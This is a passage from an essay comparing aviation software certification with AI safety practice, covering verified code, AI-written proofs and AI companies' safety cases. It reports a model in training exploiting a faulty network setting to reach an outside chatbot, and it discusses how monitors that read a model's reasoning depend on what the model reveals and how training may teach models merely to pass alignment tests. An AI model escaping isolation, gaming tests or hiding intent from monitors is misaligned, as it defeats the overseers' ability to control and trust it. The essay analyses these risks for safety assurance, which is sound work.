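Their most persuasive answer is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Certifiers also require explicit assumptions when they ask for a written operational design domain. But landing systems have a limited domain, and the developer can refuse to let them operate outside it. General-purpose AI is valuable largely because nobody has to list its uses beforehand. A company could restrict an AI to one well-understood task and certify it for that task, as it would an aircraft component, but this would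 not show that the same AI is safe for other uses.

### Cheaper proofs and cheaper code

Verifying software used to take an enormous amount of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of half a million lines would take more than 1,000 person-years.

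AI has reduced the labour needed to write code and proofs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of a programming tool into another programming language in 11 days. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, November 2026) reports an AI solution to a long-standing problem in geometry, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof. Neither project produced certified software, but together they suggest that the labour required is becoming a much weaker reason to avoid designed components.

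A certifier could rely on an AI-written proof without trusting or understanding the AI that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, which the certifier could examine. AI-written tests don't offer this protection, because an AI that misreads a requirement can write both faulty code and a test that the code passes.

Cheap verified code would help most where engineers know the right answers. In fuel management, for example, where developers use networks to save computing power, an AI might instead find a faster conventional program and prove that it gives the same results as the original. The AI could also help engineers write and verify the monitors and fallbacks that guard against a network's errors.

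Tegmark hopes to go further and turn trained networks into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that produced a Python program from a network trained to add numbers, and led to a proof that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition against which the program could be proved correct. If a similar method produced a million lines of code from a runway detector, engineers would still have no formula for what a runway looks like, and might find the code no easier to understand than the network's weights.

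Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software will match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning does best. If so, companies would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks. This doubt is partly a prediction about progress, and AI has become much better at programming since the talk. The objection remains strong for perception and conversation, where the difficulty is specifying what a correct program would do.

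Making code easier to write doesn't make its requirements right either. With today's tools, an AI might have written MCAS in an afternoon and proved that it met its requirements, including the requirement to rely on a single sensor. AI could help by searching for overlooked hazards or identifying differences between two versions of a specification. A person would still have to decide which version to adopt and, under DO-178C, justify the choice to the safety assessors.

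### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies have begun to use the language of certification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. New and unexpected behaviour can appear each time the models become more capable.

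OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It describes how the company protects against its own models from training to release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the stages:

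| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

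*Alignment* here means training the model to behave as its developers intend, and the classifiers are programs that try to detect dangerous requests. OpenAI says that alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm during research, so it isolates the models. As more people gain access to a model, the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment. This is almost the reverse of aviation, where a developer needs stronger evidence, and usually more conventional software around a network, before exposing passengers to greater risk. OpenAI tests alignment more before each expansion of access, but a certifier would ask why the results justify removing the isolation.

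The research stage comes closer to run-time assurance. OpenAI puts several barriers between its models and the internet, has teams of its strongest models try to break through them, and monitors everything the models do. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

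OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its systems stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. The halt doesn't depend on the researcher's experiment program, which is the kind of independence a certifier looks for. A certifier would also want to know how much harm a model could do before it stops. A drone's developer can calculate this from the drone's speed and turning circle, but no accepted method exists for an AI that can write software and use other people's computers.

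A certifier would also ask whether the monitors fail independently of the model. OpenAI assesses how easy each model is to monitor, and considers a model easier to monitor if its reasoning states an intention to cheat. A monitor that reads this reasoning depends partly on what the model reveals. It is more like a runway monitor that uses the network's own camera than one that calculates the aircraft's position from satellite signals.

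Training data would be another subject of the audit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to reviewing a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in the later part of training for serious conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave, to the extent that Claude can detect them. Anthropic will describe the process in its risk reports. EASA asks for considerably more in its learning assurance, including a record of where the data came from, an assessment of whether it covers the intended conditions, and a test set the developers have never used.

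That last safeguard matters for general-purpose AI too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report how well their models do on alignment tests, but outsiders often cannot tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who investigates AI risks at the research organisation METR, also sees a more basic problem in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and in company claims that are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An aviation certifier would have trouble even starting an audit, because the first step is to compare the evidence with a stated requirement.

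Cotra therefore thinks investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competing companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge whether the investigators' conclusions were reasonable. Aviation reached its present standards by learning from decades of service and public accident investigations. OpenAI's policy is to investigate failures of its safeguards even if nobody was harmed, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate, but the company itself decides when that is.

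OpenAI decides whether its own safety evidence is good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release. An aircraft maker also employs many of the engineers who check its work, but its leaders cannot approve an aircraft if EASA or the FAA does not accept the evidence.
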